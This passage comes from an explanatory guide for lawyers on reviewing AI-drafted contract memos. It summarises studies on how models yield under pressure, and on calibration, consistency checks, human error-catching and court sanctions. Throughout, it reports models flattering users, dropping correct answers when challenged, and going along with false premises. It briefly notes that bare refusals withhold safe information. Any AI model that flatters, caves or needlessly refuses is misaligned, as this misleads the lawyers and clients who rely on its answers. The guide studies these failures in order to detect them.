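*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, October 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of how models respond to pressure. The researchers asked eight models 200 questions, then pushed a particular answer for three turns. For questions with a known answer, the pushed answer was always wrong. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned off. Two judge models graded every reply. In a sample of 120 cases where the two judges agreed, human reviewers agreed with them on 118.

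By the last turn, models had adopted the user's wrong answer to only 1.3% of questions about settled facts. On logic puzzles, the rate rose from 6.4% when a single clue could disprove the user's answer to 48.0% when the model had to combine 12 or 16 clues. Across all the harder puzzles, the rate was 29.7%.

Yang and colleagues then found that models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they could reliably solve, compared with 35.5% for those they couldn't. So models mostly gave in when they had no reliable answer of their own. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer. Without reasoning, they gave in 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. The maximum-reasoning results exclude a few of Claude's replies on the largest problems, which exceeded the length limit.

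This helps explain the higher rates in the ICML study, whose models got almost a third or more of the legal questions wrong at the first attempt. The measures also differ, since the 62.1% covers any abandoned correct answer, whereas Yang and colleagues count only conversations that end with the model adopting the user's answer. Both studies found that simple disagreement changes models' answers about as effectively as an elaborate argument. In Yang's conversations, models adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, compared with 12.9% after fallacious arguments, such as appeals to authority, and 13.2% after emotional ones.

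Reasoning helped less when there was nothing to verify. Models without reasoning endorsed the user's personal choice in 77.0% of conversations. Maximum reasoning reduced Claude's endorsement rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%.

### How far the results apply to legal tools

None of these studies tested a commercial legal product. These products add their own instructions, searches and checks to a model, and any of these could increase or reduce yielding. Yang and colleagues gave models no standing instructions and asked no legal questions. The altered-text study restricted models to single-letter answers, and its best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is now several generations old. A lawyer therefore cannot assume that either study's rates apply to a current tool.

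It is more useful to distinguish claims that are easy to verify from those that are hard to verify. If the lawyer wrongly insisted that the notice period in clause 22.4 was 60 days, a current system given the clause would probably stick to the correct answer. The discount is more like one of the harder puzzles, since a model has to combine four passages to see that the sale ends it. Unlike in the puzzles, the model must first find those passages among the contract's 1,240 paragraphs. More reasoning should help with both steps, though a lawyer may not know how much reasoning a product allows the model to use.

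Questions of judgment, such as whether the buyer should close without asking the supplier, have no answer that a model can look up. A better comparison for these may be the personal choices that models often endorsed. A lawyer who asks "We're fine to go ahead, aren't we?" invites the system to agree.

A model that has only the first 270 pages of a document cannot recover the missing pages by reasoning. It can give a false confirmation even when the lawyer applies no pressure, and a system trained to resist pressure would give it just as firmly.

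## Testing an answer's confidence

When an AI gives a confident answer, a reviewer learns more by changing the question and checking the new answer against the contract than by asking "Are you sure?" The reply to "Are you sure?" is very weak evidence of whether the original answer is right.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, an October study of how models respond to follow-up messages, put 200 trivia questions to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages:

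| Second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again, to be changed only if the model is sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees and asks for the answer again | 2 | 8 |
| "I think that's wrong", with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Challenges the answer and gives the correct one | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer, without a challenge | 1 | 77 |

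When the user simply asked again, all 81 wrong answers stayed wrong and 114 of the 119 right answers stayed right. A model standing by its answer is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is correct. The empty challenge turned 71 right answers wrong and corrected only 12 wrong ones, which cut accuracy from 59.5% to 30%. "Are you sure?" probably falls somewhere between those two messages.

The model mostly followed whatever answer the user supplied, true or false. Most of the 15 losses after a correct answer were scoring errors. Starting a new conversation repaired none of the 81 mistakes. In repeat tests on Llama, Mistral and a larger Qwen model, every message that didn't contain an answer repaired less than 15% of persistent errors under the study's main scoring method.

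These are small models answering trivia questions, and Yang and colleagues found that current models hold on to easily checked facts much better. But the test is weak whatever the model's size, because "Are you sure no consent is needed?" adds no information about the supply agreement.

### Asking neutrally in a fresh session

Five other probes give the system a different task. The examples of what each can catch assume that nobody has yet noticed the 30 missing pages.

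The reviewer first repeats the question in a new conversation, with saved notes about the user turned off. The prompt should not mention the earlier answer, the client or the hoped-for result.

| Subject | Leading prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | "The sale doesn't need the supplier's consent, right?" | "Does the agreement require anyone's consent to a change in who owns or controls the customer?" |
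| Termination | "Why can the supplier terminate after any sale?" | "When, if ever, may the supplier terminate because the customer's ownership has changed?" |
| Other effects | "I'm satisfied there's nothing else in here. Do you agree?" | "Which provisions would operate differently if someone else acquired the customer?" |
| Closing | "We plan to close on Friday, which should be fine." | "What, if anything, does the agreement require before the customer's shares change hands?" |

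In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such differences for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They started with 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A model turned each question into ten statements for or against the same view, ranging from a plain assertion to "I am convinced that". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the resulting 440 questions and statements ten times. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar traits.

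Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as users expressed more certainty. The researchers then had models restate the user's statement as a question before answering it. On their statistical scale, where a lower number means less sycophancy, answers to unchanged statements scored 1.13. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" lowered the score to 0.51, restating the statement as a question lowered it to 0.16, and having a separate model do the restating lowered it to −0.55.

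None of the 40 questions had a correct answer, so the study does not establish that rephrasing makes answers more accurate. Part of the gap may also arise because a question states no view, so a judge scoring the answers has less to mark as agreement. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 summary for general readers, leaves questions with a factually correct answer to future work. Rephrasing takes little effort, so a lawyer may as well do it, but the new answer still needs checking.

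One kind of leading question may make a model agree more often while another does not. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to answer yes or no to questions about 20 personal choices, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. On average, models agreed 48% of the time when the question was neutral, 41% when the user ended with "right?" and 68% when the user ended with "maybe?". Asking "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points over the neutral question. For GPT-5.6 Luna, "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points, but "I've settled on" raised it by 48 points. A firm that tested its system only with "right?" could wrongly conclude that leading questions don't make it agree more often.

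Even neutral wording affects the result. When the question named both options, average agreement fell from 48% to 31%, because models more often said no to each. Asking about consent in both directions is therefore worthwhile, with "May the customer's shares change hands without the supplier's consent?" as the second question. The system has contradicted itself if it gives the same answer to both.

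If an answer from a new session differs from the memo, the reviewer knows which clause to read next. In the invented example, the answer to the neutral question about termination includes the words about competitors that the memo had dropped. If the answer matches the memo, the reviewer can rule out only the influence of the earlier conversation. The new session has the same 270 pages, so it repeats that no consent is needed.

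### Asking for the opposing party

The reviewer then opens another session and writes: "You act for the supplier, which wants to stop the sale or get better terms. List every provision that helps it, with exact quotations and page numbers." The buyer's question was about restrictions, but the supplier would also be interested in money, so the answer now includes the lost discount in Schedule 6.

It also includes a confident argument that clause 17 gives the supplier a veto over the sale, although that clause covers only product specifications. Models can produce a plausible case for almost anything. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. After a model answered a question correctly, they showed it the argument it had written for a wrong answer. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of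 their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

The models ran with reasoning turned off, which probably made them easier to sway. Even so, pasting the supplier's case back into the conversation and asking which side is right is a bad idea. The reviewer should use the opposing memo as a list of passages to look up. The memo is useful if it cites even one relevant provision that the first memo missed, however weak its other arguments are. If it cites nothing new, that is mild evidence that the pages the system received contain nothing else relevant.

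### Planting a false premise

This probe uses a question with a mistake in it, such as "When must the customer pay the 2% change-of-control fee?" The agreement contains no such fee, so a reply that gives a payment date repeats the mistake.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. She joined the majority, so an answer that explains her supposed dissent fails, however plausible it is. In other examples, the paper also marks down bare refusals because they withhold information that the system could safely have given. Replying "I can't advise on fees" would likewise leave the lawyer believing that the fee exists.

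A direct question may be too easy a test. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the statements when they stood alone but went along with 89.6% of them inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and went along with 31.0%. Qwen3.5-Plus did best inside a task, going along with 19.3%.

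The tasks discouraged extra commentary, which made a correction less likely. The study also tried up to ten versions of each task and seems to have counted a failure if the model failed on any of them, so the failure rate for a single request is probably lower. Still, lawyers often put their assumptions into drafting requests. A more realistic test would be "Draft a paragraph for the board on when the 2% change-of-control fee falls due." The reviewer should run it in a separate session and delete the result, so that the imaginary fee doesn't end up in real advice.

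If the system accepts the false premise, the reviewer should check every assumption in the original request. A correction is harder to interpret, because a system that denies everything it cannot find will also correct the false premise. The reviewer can test for this by asking a question with a true premise, such as "Who must sign the supplier's consent under the second amendment?" In the example, the system replies that there is no second amendment. The reviewer has a copy of it, so the reply shows that pages are missing.

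### Permitting "not found" and "unclear"

A yes-or-no question gives the system no way to report that the text doesn't settle the point. The next version of the prompt adds: "Answer yes or no only if you can quote a provision that settles the question. Answer 'not found' if no passage addresses it, and 'unclear' if the passages support more than one reading."

A reviewer who gets "not found" goes back to check which pages the system received, while one who gets "unclear" refers the question to a lawyer. In the example, the answer about consent changes from "no" to "not found", which is accurate for the first 270 pages and no longer leads the buyer to think that the sale can go ahead.

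Models don't always use such an option when they should. In another test, Molfetta and colleagues replaced the right answers to legal exam questions with "None of the provided options is correct". Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 51.8%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 77.6% to 46.4%. Gemini scored 65.4% when it saw only the original options without the question, so it was better at guessing which option looked right than at recognising that none was.

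The option can also make a model too cautious. Tran let Qwen2.5-7B abstain if it was not confident, after asking it each question a second time. It abstained on 94% of the answers that were wrong both times, but also on 62% of those that were right both times. Those shares imply that about 90% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with 58% before, but that it withheld about 71 correct answers along with 76 wrong ones. If half of a contract review comes back as "unclear", the lawyer has to do that half by hand.

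### Asking for the passage that would defeat the conclusion

The last probe is: "Which passage in the agreement, if any, would most weaken the conclusion that the sale needs no consent? Quote it exactly and give the page." It is the most useful of the five because the reviewer can read the passage instead of relying on the system's opinion of it. A good system given all 300 pages should return paragraph 3 of the second amendment. With only 270 pages, the system in the example returns clause 30.1, on assignment, which a lawyer can quickly rule out for a share sale.

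Tran's results on retrieved evidence suggest why the exact passage matters. After four models had answered a question wrong twice, they were given the best matching sentence from a reference document. They corrected 67% to 76% of their errors when that sentence contained the correct answer, but only 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also led models to abandon correct answers, with only 30% to 78% staying right, depending on the model. The reviewer should therefore judge the passage before accepting any new conclusion the system draws from it.

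A reply of "not found" is weak support for the memo, because it covers only the text the system had.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Asking a model the same question many times shows how stable its answer is. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeal cases in which one judge had dissented and had a model summarise the facts and each side's best arguments. Three other models then each chose which party should win, 20 times per case, with random variation set to its minimum. If 14 of a model's 20 answers favoured the same party, its stability on that case was 70%.

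Across repeated runs, Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument. Disagreement between runs can therefore indicate an open legal question as well as a mistake. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of the ordinary meaning of words in legal disputes, also reports unstable answers.

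Stability did not make a model accurate. Claude 3.5, the most stable, agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time. There was little reason to expect a high score on cases that divided the judges, but a lawyer who saw the same answer 20 times might well have expected it to match the court's.

Counting agreement is easy when there are only two possible answers, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. "90 days" and "ninety days" mean the same thing, while "three months' notice" means something different. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask the same question about ten times and group two answers together only if each implies the other. "The supplier may terminate after any change of control" implies that it may terminate after a takeover by a competitor, but not the reverse, so the two answers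 go into separate groups.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over those groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only the counts:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all differ. In the invented example, the system still has only 270 pages:

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy | Correct? |
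|---|---|---|---|
| What is the notice period in clause 22.4? | 90 days (10) | 0 | Yes |
| Which case favours a narrow reading? | Four different invented cases (4, 3, 2, 1) | 1.28 | No |
| Does buying the parent company count? | Yes (6), no (4) | 0.67 | Open to argument |
| Does the sale need consent? | No (10) | 0 | No |

The method works well for invented cases, since a model that makes up a name often makes up a different one next time. For a long memo, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and compare new answers with the original. In their main tests, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about 79% of pairs, compared with 69% for a measure based on wording alone. The models they tested are now old, and the questions covered trivia, science and arithmetic but not law.

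The last row of the table is the important one for the buyer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. All ten runs read the same 270 pages, so they repeat the same mistake and the entropy is zero, as it is for the correct notice period. A hundred runs would give the same result. The entropy would also be zero if every run misread a clause the same way or relied on the same outdated rule.

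To expose such an error, the reviewer has to change something the runs share, such as the uploaded copy, the software that extracts the text or the model. Changing only the model does not help if the new model receives the same incomplete file. In the appeal-case test, the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%, perhaps because all three worked from the same summaries.

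### Measuring calibration on past work

Some systems will state a percentage for how likely an answer is to be right. A firm can test how reliable that percentage is by recording it before anyone checks the answer, then recording whether the answer was correct. The log should include every answer or a random sample, because a log of only the answers that looked suspicious will make the system seem worse than it is.

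Suppose the firm has 100 checked answers:

| Stated confidence (invented example) | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 19 points |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | −5 points |

The system is overconfident by 19 points when it states 95%. A common summary, expected calibration error, is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level: (50 × 19 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 10.5 points. That average doesn't show the 19-point gap, which is the largest and affects the answers a busy lawyer is most likely to trust.

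Fifty answers give only a rough estimate. The 95% range for 38 out of 50, by the Wilson method, runs from about 63% to 86%, so the true gap could be anywhere from 9 to 32 points. Chance is still a poor explanation, because a system that was right 95% of the time would score this low less than once in 100,000 sets of 50. Narrowing the range to about five points either way would take around 280 answers. If the 50 answers came from only a few contracts, the uncertainty is greater, because their errors may not be independent.

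A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If the system had stated 76% for all 50 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the score would not have helped anyone find the 12 mistakes. The firm should also check whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In Tran's test, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, Qwen2.5-7B stated higher confidence in the right one only about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

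The same model was underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 28%, but 59% of its answers were right. After the user challenged its answers and supplied wrong ones, its average confidence fell to 10% and its accuracy to 44%. A log of first answers is a poor guide to answers given after a challenge, so the firm should record the two separately.

A score measured on one kind of document may not apply to another. Farquhar and colleagues found that an error detector trained on labelled examples did worse on questions from a different dataset. Suppose that 40 of the firm's 50 answers concerned short contracts without amendments, and 36 of those (90%) were right. The other ten concerned long, amended contracts with scanned pages, and only two (20%) were right. The overall accuracy of 76% would be too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

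The supply agreement belongs with the second group. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, as the 95% confidence interval for two out of ten is about 6% to 51%. But even the top of that range is far below the system's stated confidence of 95%, so the firm should disregard that figure for this agreement and read the clauses.

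## Dividing the review between people and software

All the checks so far depend on the reviewer recognising an error when they see it. People often miss errors in AI work that looks finished, so it matters who carries out each check.

### How well people catch errors

Schwarcz and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, the legal tool Vincent AI, or no AI. Some hallucinations remained in the work done with o1-preview, while students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those working without AI. The trial counted only the errors in the finished work, so it doesn't show what share of errors students noticed and removed.

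Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured detection directly, but with programmers. Each of 36 participants built six small Python functions with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Their average confidence was close to four out of five whether they fixed the defect or missed it, and they rated their confidence four or five on 34 of the 43 misses.

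Participants went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges, and only a test that included a refund could have exposed the mistake. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of them they didn't recognise what it meant.

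The percentages don't apply to contracts, because a lawyer can't test an analysis the way a programmer can run code and see a wrong total. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low. Generic checks are probably weak in legal review too, since rereading a memo to see whether it makes sense is one. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, a lawyer read two briefs in full on the day he filed them. One misstated authorities in eleven places, and its errors included an invented case. None of the citations caught his attention, so he checked none of them.

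An agreeable AI system can also narrow what a person looks for. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was "three even numbers", but it is easy to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. These are the results for four of the five versions of the chatbot:

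| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Batista and Griffiths explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. After seeing an example *d*, a person's belief in a possible rule *h* should be proportional to:

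p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is how strongly the user believes the rule before seeing the example, and p(d | h) is how likely the example is if the rule is true. The calculation assumes the example comes from the real rule. If the chatbot picks an example to fit the user's guess, the example would have appeared whether the guess was right or wrong, so it is not evidence for the guess, but a user who doesn't know how the example was picked still becomes more confident.

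Checking the examples for accuracy would not have helped, because they could all be valid. A lawyer who believes that termination is the only risk, and keeps asking for termination clauses, will also receive real clauses and become more certain. The experiment was a low-stakes puzzle that took about five minutes, and a lawyer can open the contract and look beyond the AI's selection. Sampling rejected paragraphs is one way to do this because, much like the random sequences, they were not chosen to fit a theory.

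### Which reviewer suits which failure

Each available reviewer is good at finding some errors and likely to repeat or overlook others:

| Reviewer | Best use | Errors it is likely to share or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model, same conversation | Finding the passage behind a claim | Its own misreadings, the user's framing, missing pages |
| Same model, fresh session | Errors caused by the earlier conversation | Blind spots from training, missing pages |
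| Different model | Misgrounding and missed provisions | Provisions that look irrelevant; missing pages if it gets the same extracted text |
| Rule-based checker | Page counts, citation numbers, cross-references, undefined terms | Anything that depends on meaning |
| Junior lawyer | Opening sources and comparing them with claims | Unusual provisions; errors in a senior colleague's work |
| Specialist | Interpretation, unusual provisions, misplaced doubt | Routine slips, if the memo reads well |

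A rule-based checker follows fixed instructions and does not generate an answer. It can extract every reference to a clause and confirm that the clause exists, or look up every case citation in a database. It would flag *Marlow Castings* but pass the lease decision, whose name and number match. It would also find nothing wrong with paragraph 9 of Schedule 6, which contains no broken reference.

The material given to a fresh session matters a great deal. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents. Fresh sessions of the same model then reviewed the documents. Some received only the document, and others also received the conversation in which the developer had settled the design.

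With the conversation, the model found 94.8% of the decisions that the document had dropped, compared with 62.4% without it. For defects visible in the document itself, the rates were almost equal, at 87.5% and 88.4%. A session given only the memo is similarly limited, since it can detect a conflict between two paragraphs but has no access to page 288. It needs the agreement and the client's neutral question, but not the earlier chat.

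Better material helped more than repeating the review. Without the conversation, the model missed 43 of the 141 dropped decisions in all three of its runs. A five-stage automated review took about five times as long as a single review and found fewer of all the planted defects (44.9% against 50.4%). These figures are a poor guide to performance on contracts, because models judged what counted as a detection and the longest conversations had about 11,000 words, compared with 135,000 in the supply agreement. But they give no reason to think that adding stages will make up for missing sources.

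Having a different model do the second review is still better than rerunning the first model. Human expertise helps too. In the programming study, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm should therefore give the unusual provisions to someone who knows supply contracts, even if a colleague is better at using the software.

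### What professional and court rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. In a passage that the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas quotes, the opinion tells managing lawyers to establish clear policies on AI. Supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues meet their duties, and must make sure those colleagues are trained. Under the opinion, how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task.

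Florida's rule is narrower and stricter. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Signers also represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their knowledge. The statement about authorities has no such limit, so a signer who honestly believed a fake case was real would still seem to have breached the rule. Possible sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The amendment took effect on 15 June 2026, together with an order that bars Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use.

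Under New York's Part 161, people who use AI for court papers must understand its capabilities and limitations and make sure that their submissions are accurate and cite no fictitious authority, according to NY Daily Record (2026).

In June 2025, in a second judgment in *Ayinde*, the High Court in England said that lawyers who use AI for research have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on AI research done by others. The court also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure lawyers comply.

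The Florida and New York rules would not apply to the invented memo, because nobody is filing it in court. They also concern what a document says, so a brief could comply with Florida's wording on authorities and still omit an important clause. The relevant duties for the buyer's lawyer are competence and supervision, which cover a missed consent requirement as well as a fake case.

### How courts divide responsibility

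Five lawyers signed the briefs in *Lexos*, and the court found all five in breach because a signer cannot delegate the duty to check the law. It set the penalties by role. The lawyer who used ChatGPT paid $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in that court. One of his prompts told ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order rejecting the other side's motion, with case law to support it. Two lawyers who signed the briefs without reading them paid $3,000 each. The local lawyer, who read the briefs but checked no citations, paid $1,000. The court did not fine the junior lawyer, whose seniors had neither asked nor expected him to review the law.

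Two of the lawyers pointed to their firm's ban on AI. The court found the ban inadequate without training, enforcement or a way to verify citations, and noted that it did not bind lawyers from other firms who worked on the same case.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware treated local counsel more leniently in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in breach over AI-generated authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Local counsel had said that he received the brief at the last minute, and he took responsibility for its errors anyway. Because he was still found in breach, the decision does not support filing a colleague's work unchecked. It also does not guarantee leniency elsewhere, since the local lawyer in *Lexos* had also received the drafts on the due date and accepted his duty,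 but still had to pay.

Other courts have drawn similar distinctions. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, Judge Choe-Groves warned but did not sanction a lawyer who had disclosed his own AI errors.

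The safest reading of these cases is that each check needs a named person responsible for it, and that the lawyer who signs must see the results and the sources. It is not enough for that lawyer to be told that a junior checked the work, particularly if nobody told the junior what to check. Some work may have to stay with lawyers altogether. A proposed Florida Bar opinion would keep AI agents out of any activity that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026).

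### A review plan for the supply agreement

The plan below allows three minutes to read each page carefully, or 15 hours for the whole agreement, plus ten minutes for each authority and six for each claim. These times are invented, and a firm should replace them with its own.

| Order | Check (invented example) | Who | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare page counts and test quotations from the whole file | Program, then junior lawyer | 0.5 |
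| 2 | Read the definitions, termination clauses and amendments (45 pages) twice | Junior lawyer and specialist, separately | 4.5 |
| 3 | Mark all 1,240 paragraphs, then read the 40 marked relevant or unclear | Different model, then specialist | 2 |
| 4 | Read a random 300 of the 1,200 rejected paragraphs | Second junior lawyer, without seeing the labels | 3.75 |
| 5 | Look up the 12 authorities and their quotations | Citation checker, then junior lawyer | 2 |
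| 6 | Compare the 40 claims with their sources and check that the law is current | Junior lawyer | 4 |
| 7 | Decide questions of interpretation and correct the memo | Specialist | 2 |
| | **Total** | | **18.75** |

Nobody on the team opens the memo until step 5.

The review of the original memo stops at step 1 because the file reader processed only 270 of the 300 pages. The team discards the memo after half an hour, uploads a complete copy of the file, asks the question again and restarts the plan with the new answer. If it had checked the authorities and claims first, it would have spent six hours on a memo it had to discard.

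The team should also decide in advance when to give up on the AI memo and read the agreement from start to finish. A reasonable rule is to do so if any of the following happens:

- After a second upload, the team still can't establish that the system received every page.
- The new memo denies or leaves out a provision that could stop or delay the sale.
- The sample in step 4 contains a relevant paragraph.

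A single relevant paragraph in the sample is enough to trigger the last condition because the sample covers only a quarter of the 1,200 rejected paragraphs. Finding one suggests there are about four in total, three of them still unread. If the new memo misses only the discount, which step 3 catches, the specialist can add it and keep the memo.

### The record to keep

The record should let another lawyer repeat the review without asking the first team what it did. It starts with the exact question, the date, the product and model, and a list of the files with their page counts. The team also keeps the extracted text, any log, and the memo exactly as the system produced it.

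Each claim then gets its own entry. For the memo's statement that no provision requires consent, the entry lists the passage the reviewer opened (second amendment, paragraph 3, page 288), the result ("contradicted"), the correction, and the reviewer's name. It also lists what remains unchecked, such as whether the supplier has already consented in a separate letter. An entry like "Reviewed, looks fine" is useless because it could describe any check. The paragraph list, the reasons for exclusions and the results of the sample belong in the same file.

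Some courts have asked for part of this information. In *Dorsey v. Jones* (2025), the judge ordered a litigant to include a sworn statement with any future filing prepared with AI, identifying the tool and the pages or paragraphs it was used for. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists one that also requires confirmation that all the AI-generated material is accurate. Florida courts can no longer require such disclosure, but the record is still useful there if a judge asks how a false citation got through.

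### Does the checking cancel the time saved?

If the same job would take 25 hours without AI (15 to read the agreement, 6 for research and 4 for drafting), the plan's 18.75 hours would save 6.25, or a quarter. Reading the whole agreement in place of steps 2 to 4 would raise the total to 23.5 hours and cut the saving to 1.5. If the sample triggers a full reading at step 4, the team will already have spent 10.75 hours and may need up to 25 more, for a total of up to 35.75 hours.

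For a single important contract, then, the objection is largely right. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because a colleague's memo also needs checking and the 25 hours don't include time for that. Schwarcz and colleagues found much larger productivity gains, of between 34% and 140% on five of their six tasks. But some hallucinations remained in the o1-preview group's work, so the students had probably checked it less thoroughly than this plan requires.

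How much to check should depend on what a mistake would cost. A full reading takes 4.75 hours more than steps 2 to 4, which costs $1,900 at $400 an hour. If losing the supply agreement would cost the buyer $2 million, the extra reading is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of that loss by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The sample would probably miss a single decisive paragraph, so the buyer's lawyer should read the whole agreement. For a contract whose loss would cost $50,000, the extra reading would have to lower the chance of loss by 3.8 percentage points, and the sample may well be enough.

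A lawyer who plans to read everything can still use the AI memo, but should open it last. By then the lawyer has a list of relevant provisions and needs to look up only those the memo adds.
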